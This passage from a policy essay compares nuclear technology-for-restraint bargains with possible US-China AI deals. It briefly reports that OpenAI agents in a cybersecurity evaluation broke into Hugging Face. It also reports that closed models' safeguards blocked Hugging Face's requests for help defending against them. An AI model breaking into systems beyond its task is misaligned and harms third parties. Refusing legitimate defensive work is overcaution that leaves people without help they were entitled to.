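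*Supply to Deny* (Gibbons, 2019) examines how the offer of nuclear technology influences countries before they receive any. After India's nuclear test, most major suppliers would help only countries that joined non-proliferation agreements. Case studies indicate that the prospect of nuclear technology helped persuade Indonesia, Japan and Egypt, among others, to join. Membership then made it harder to pursue a weapons programme later. This is consistent with Fuhrmann's finding that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start one.

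The selection problem affects this evidence too, because a government with no interest in a bomb could sign and collect the reward without giving up anything it wanted. A leading state can also attach strict conditions to its help only while the recipient cannot get the same technology elsewhere on easier terms. Egypt, for example, turned to Russia for its first nuclear power station without accepting the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets IAEA inspectors look more widely for undeclared work.

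### Which technologies can stay civilian

The record supports a division within civilian nuclear technology more than one between civilian and military technology as a whole.

| Technology | What it offers a weapons programme | Main obstacle to misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor with imported fuel | Trained staff, and plutonium locked inside used fuel | The supplier can stop the fuel and take back the used rods |
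| Research reactor | Trained staff, and in some designs plutonium well suited to bombs | Inspection, and the need for a reprocessing plant |
| Reprocessing plant | Plutonium ready for use | Inspection |
| Enrichment plant | Highly enriched uranium | Inspection |

A power reactor can stay civilian because a country needs another plant before it can make a bomb from what the reactor produces. An enrichment plant has no such barrier, because the same machines can make both reactor fuel and weapons material. They raise the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% in nature to about 4% for reactor fuel or about 90% for a weapon. Reaching 4% takes roughly three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90%, and reaching 60% takes about 98% of it.

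Even the safest arrangement passes on some knowledge, and a capable country can also use published research, as India did when it built a reprocessing plant using published chemistry. Refusing to share warhead safety devices raised the opposite concern, that the recipient's existing weapons would remain unsafe. A reactor supplier can reduce the risk of accidents without sharing the step that leads to a weapon.

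### The dispute over enrichment

William Foster, who led the American delegation to the treaty negotiations, told the Senate in 1968 that the United States would not regard uranium enrichment in itself as a breach of Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (quoted in Devanney, *A Desecrated Pledge*). A member can therefore legally build an enrichment plant under inspection and decide later whether to use it for weapons.

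Suppliers have tried to limit which countries receive civilian nuclear technology. In February 2004 President George W. Bush said the United States supported refusing enrichment and reprocessing technology to any country without a full-scale working plant. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing "Rights" Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* defends this policy, arguing that Article IV leaves such decisions to suppliers. The United States has also held that a country loses its claim to nuclear help if it breaks its non-proliferation promises, a position set out in New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV*.

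The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in a 2009 agreement with the United States, and then bought four power reactors from South Korea. In return, the United States promised the Emirates terms no worse than their neighbours'. Saudi Arabia has sought an American agreement that would permit enrichment, and its crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran built a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. If the United States let Saudi Arabia enrich, the Emirates would have grounds to reopen their own agreement.

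Iran, by contrast, built its own enrichment plants. A 2015 agreement limited them, but the United States withdrew from it in 2018. By June 2025, according to the IAEA, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, far above what power reactors use. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites that month and began a second war against Iran on 28 February 2026.

The treaty's members met in New York two months later for a review conference, which ended on 22 May as the third in a row without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded facilities. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus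 Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the American delegate accused Iran of denying inspectors access and enriching uranium to levels with no civilian purpose, and the Iranian delegate said that Iran had no nuclear activity when the war began.

Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talks on disarmament. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. Their disarmament obligations under the treaty therefore remain as vague as they were in 1968. But the treaty still binds all 191 members, and the two previous conferences failed because of disputes over the Middle East and Ukraine, so this conference is weak evidence that trading civilian technology for restraint has stopped working.

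The attacks on Iran's nuclear plants may matter more. Safeguards are supposed to reassure other governments enough that they leave a civilian programme alone. Iran had already lost much of that reassurance by restricting inspectors and enriching uranium to high levels, but other governments will also notice that Iran had declared the locations of the plants that were bombed. Iran's power station at Bushehr has caused far less alarm than the enrichment plants. It runs on Russian fuel under a contract that sends the used rods back to Russia.

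## How far the nuclear cases carry over to AI

Russia can fuel Iran's power station at Bushehr without giving Iran a bomb because Iran would need another kind of plant to turn the fuel into a weapon, and Russia can stop the deliveries. A deal to share AI would likewise need a barrier to turning the shared technology into a weapon and a way for the supplier to cut off access.

### Useful and dangerous AI

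Few AI systems are as hard to turn into a weapon as a power reactor is. A general-purpose model that can write software can also be used to find weaknesses in other people's software, because both tasks take the same skill. Narrow systems are safer to share, since a model that only forecasts the weather can't be used to attack computer systems.

The main weakness in Stafford and Trager's comparison of ordinary AI with civilian nuclear energy is that a power reactor does not enrich uranium, whereas in their model, each gift of ordinary AI also moves the laggard closer to transformative AI.

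The closest thing in AI to the distinction between reactors and enrichment plants is the distinction between running a model and training one. A leader could help its rival run existing models if the rival agreed not to train larger ones. Such a bargain is harder over AI than over reactors because the same chips can train models and run them, and because developers can get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies at once.

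Almost any industry can use AI, while a reactor mainly makes electricity, so a leader in AI has more to offer a rival than a leader in nuclear technology does. But in Stafford and Trager's model, if ordinary AI is valuable enough, no deal is possible, whatever the gap between leader and rival.

### Controlling the supply

Western control of uranium ore delayed the Soviet Union much less than General Groves expected, because the Soviets found enough ore in Central Asia and Eastern Europe. Advanced chips are easier to control, because they come from a few factories that rely on a few toolmakers.

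Uranium has one advantage over chips as a basis for a bargain, because physics sets a minimum amount for a bomb. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one weapon, and no better design could reduce that to 25 grams. AI has no known minimum of this kind, since better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given result. Scarce chips therefore make a bargain easier to reach but help less and less to sustain it, especially as China learns to make more of its own.

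The leader can also withdraw some kinds of AI faster than any nuclear supply. A reactor typically runs for a year or two on one load of fuel, which gives a customer time to look for another supplier. The operator of an AI model can close an account immediately. This protects the leader but makes the offer less valuable to the laggard, which could lose access without warning.

A leader can cut off access to an AI model more easily than states could withdraw nuclear help, but it cannot take back a model's weights once it has shared them. If Khrushchev had sent China the sample bomb he promised, China would have had one bomb and would still have had to work out how to make another. Anyone who receives a model's weights can make as many copies as they like, and the leader can never be sure that every copy has been deleted.

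### Companies own the technology

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the American government the owner of the country's fissile material and the plants that produced it, so the nuclear material Eisenhower offered other countries in 1953 already belonged to the government. The government does not own the training methods of OpenAI or Anthropic. It can forbid those companies to export a method far more easily than it can make them give one to a Chinese competitor.

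Private ownership also makes a bargain harder on both sides, because companies can give away what their government hoped to trade. When an American developer publishes the weights of a good model, Chinese laboratories get it without promising anything. Beijing can probably impose a limit on its best-known laboratories, since it persuaded many Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia's H20. But several of those laboratories publish their own weights, and Beijing cannot control the models after that.

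The heads of some American AI companies want governments to agree on rules. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the appeals that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI made to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Amodei suggested starting with promises that any country could make, such as not using AI to develop biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to check each other's commitments and, later, a global alert system. Altman said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. But OpenAI makes that decision, so the American government could not offer such a slowdown to Beijing in a negotiation.

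### A gap measured in months

After the superpowers agreed on the purpose of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they took another eighteen months to produce a text that the UN General Assembly would approve. If an AI treaty took as long, a laggard that started seven months behind and kept pace would end up eleven months past the leader's starting point, and any terms that named particular models or chips would by then be out of date, before anyone had signed them.

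*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. It estimates that if both countries paused without enforcing the pause on everyone else, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The speed of AI makes a bargain harder and favours terms that adjust automatically, such as a rule that the leader shares whatever is older than a certain age.

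### When the developer could lose control

A warhead does nothing until a person or an accident sets it off, but a developer could lose control of an AI system that acts on its own, and the harm could cross borders. In a small example from July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI outperforms humans at every task. A government that takes such forecasts seriously has a selfish reason to want its rival's laboratories to be careful. This shared danger makes a bargain easier, which is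 AI's clearest advantage over the nuclear cases.

Stafford and Trager's bargain lets the leader continue its research, but the danger of losing control of AI favours a different one. If the leader might lose control too, the laggard would be right to ask it to stop as well, and both would find a transfer of capable technology less attractive.

Both governments would also have to believe the danger is real. Before meeting Xi Jinping on 24 September 2026, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI, "exactly where it is". He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. A few hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg notes that Xi's wording closely matched what speakers had told the Security Council the day before, and let Beijing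 present itself as the responsible party. Neither statement shows how much progress either leader would give up to reduce the risk.

### Sharing resources, access or profits

Most proposals for sharing AI's benefits are aimed at poorer countries, not rivals. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, sorts these proposals by what the giver would share. A summary of the same title by Clare, Manning and Dennis sets out the drawbacks of each.

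| What the giver shares | Examples | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for developing AI | A common pool of computing power, training for engineers, data, information on how to train models | Spreads powerful dual-use technology and could slow progress at the frontier |
| Access to finished systems | Lower prices in poorer countries, government loans to finance exports | Needs safeguards against misuse |
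| Profits | A global fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays out the dividends | Hard to set up, and may leave recipients with no say in how AI develops |

Some obstacles apply to all three. Companies and governments may refuse to share anything valuable, or may use the recipient's dependence to pressure it. Sharing may also be unnecessary, because the market is spreading AI anyway. According to Clare and colleagues, people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times.

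This last obstacle matters for any leading state that hopes to attach conditions to the AI it shares, because customers can refuse the conditions if they have another supplier, as in the nuclear trade. China already offers an alternative. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that China presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI.

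Dennis and colleagues also suggest that sharing could reduce the pressure to race, because coming second is less harmful if the winner shares enough of what it gains. This reasoning applies to rivals. In Stafford and Trager's main example, a state that comes second loses 4 points per period, and a deal holds only if the gap is exactly 2. Suppose the leader could promise to treat a defeated laggard well enough to cut the laggard's loss to 1, while the leader would still lose 4 if it came second. The laggard would then accept a deal at any gap, and the leader would keep one at a gap of 1 or 2, so deals would hold at two gaps instead of one.

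Keeping the promise must take little away from the leader, though. If the leader had to give up the missing 3 points per period from its winnings, victory would be worth so much less that the leader would have little reason to make the deal. A believable assurance that the laggard would be safe might therefore achieve more than a share of the profits. The leader would have to keep either promise only after it had won, when the laggard could no longer enforce it.

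### Defensive models in return for restraint

Under another proposal, the United States would give rivals narrow AI models built for defence, for example to protect computer networks or detect new diseases. In return, the rivals would stop the riskiest work on advanced general-purpose models and promise not to steal American model weights. These narrow models would be useful to the rivals without strengthening them much, which avoids the main objection to sharing capabilities.

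Hugging Face's experience in July raises doubts about this plan. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that the team had tried to use closed American models to fight off OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. According to Roytburg, the team used an open model from China instead. The safeguards presumably blocked the requests because defending a network takes much the same knowledge as attacking one. A model good enough to be worth having may therefore be hard to limit to defence. China also already has such models and would be unlikely to give up its most advanced research to get another.

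A narrow model is too little to offer a government in return for abandoning its frontier programme. The government would probably want something that protected its position in the world, such as a veto over how the leader uses its most powerful systems. Granting that would mean sharing power, which the proposal tries to avoid. Rewarding restraint may also encourage other countries to start dangerous programmes so that they have something to give up in exchange.

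### A treaty against superintelligence

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would bind the leading state as well as the trailing one. The United States and China would head a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers know how to build it safely. The two countries would be the first members of the coalition's executive council.

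The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to keep any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, they would need five years to reach the banned level, but only 18 days to reach the level that requires approval. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms.

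The ban would start well below the present frontier. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its R1 model, four times the limit, and published the result in January 2025. If every new model had to stay under the limit, America's much larger stock of chips would give it little advantage in training. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American lead, and they list leaks of sensitive information through verification among its other drawbacks.

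The draft offers technology mainly to third countries. Those that joined could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while holdouts could face sanctions. This resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer to states without the bomb. But the recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons and went on improving them, whereas the two leading AI powers would have to stop too. That makes the draft fairer than the nuclear bargain, and far more demanding of the strongest states. Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not yet exist and propose building up to it in stages.

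### A deal the United States and China could try

A smaller deal might relax the American controls on rented computing power. China would cap the size of its training runs slightly above its largest so far and admit inspectors to its large data centres. The United States would let Chinese companies rent much more computing power abroad than the November 2026 rule allows without a licence, but only in monitored data centres used solely to run finished models. The values in the table are invented.

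| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What it gives | Large training runs, at a cost of 3 per year | More rented computing power, at a cost of 1 per year |
| What it gets | Computing power worth 5 per year | Slower Chinese progress worth 4 per year |
| Net gain per year | 2 | 3 |
| How it could cheat | Train a large model in secret and keep renting | Cut off the supply after China has fallen behind |

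If China cheated, it would get 5 per year instead of 2 until someone found out and the deal ended. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, keeping the deal forever is worth 20 to China, and cheating is worth 5/(0.1 + 0.9d), where d is the chance of discovery each year. Cheating is worth less than keeping the deal once d exceeds about 17%. Inspectors could probably detect cheating that often for very large training runs, which are hard to hide. But their task gets harder as Chinese chips improve. If the rented computing power were worth only 4 to China, d would have to exceed 33%.

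The United States would gain little by cheating early, because it would save 1 per year and China would soon resume training. But the deal gives China computing power instead of know-how, so the gap between the two countries would probably widen. Eventually the United States might no longer care whether China resumed training.

China has to allow for that possibility and for ordinary changes of policy. Suppose a cutoff would leave China worse off by 10 because it had fallen further behind. The deal would then be worth joining only if the chance of a cutoff were below about 22% per year, since 0.9 × 22% × 10 is roughly the 2 that China gains each year. If the loss were 20, the limit would be 11%.

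After Washington's reversals over chip sales in 2025, a cautious Chinese official would put the risk well above either figure. The American promise to keep supplying is therefore the weakest condition in this deal, weaker than the Chinese promise not to train. Sharing training methods would keep the gap from widening, but the companies own those methods.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

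The two governments have so far agreed to much less. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), its account of what the two governments had agreed, and China's State Council published its own. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both. Both accounts announce a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The wording is almost identical, except that the American text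 calls AI "super intelligence" and dates the next exchange "by November 2026" rather than "in November 2026". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

Neither passage on AI includes a limit on what anyone may develop or an offer to relax chip controls, which Roytburg describes as one of Xi's main requests for the visit.

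Much of the incident channel was still unsettled. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, listed open questions for the November exchange: what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what should happen if one side fails to report. On 11 November Bessent still hoped to build the channel and to exchange standards for testing models, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Exchanging testing standards would be a modest form of sharing safety technology.

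Beijing links these talks to chips. The China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) called it contradictory for Washington to promote cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen a week later, on 19 November, the day the new American limits on rented computing power took effect. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

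Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement goes further than a November 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. It restricts how the two armed forces use AI but not how capable their systems become, and neither side has an obvious way to check that the other is complying. In the same interview, Bessent called the American laboratories' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is an argument for withholding technology.

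It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Bessent had planned to discuss AI in Shenzhen, and the governments may count those talks as the exchange. But on 24 November, five days after the presidents met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

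The United States sells China some chips, and the two governments discuss restraint in AI development, but the United States does not offer chips or other technology in exchange for restraint. A technology-sharing bargain would link technology to restraint, for instance by trading looser chip controls for a limit on training.

The incident channel could still be a useful first step, because each government would make a small promise and the other could see whether it was kept. But a government that reports that one of its companies' agents has broken into foreign computers also reveals to its rival what those agents can do. In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri points out that notification helps only after something has gone wrong, and suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.
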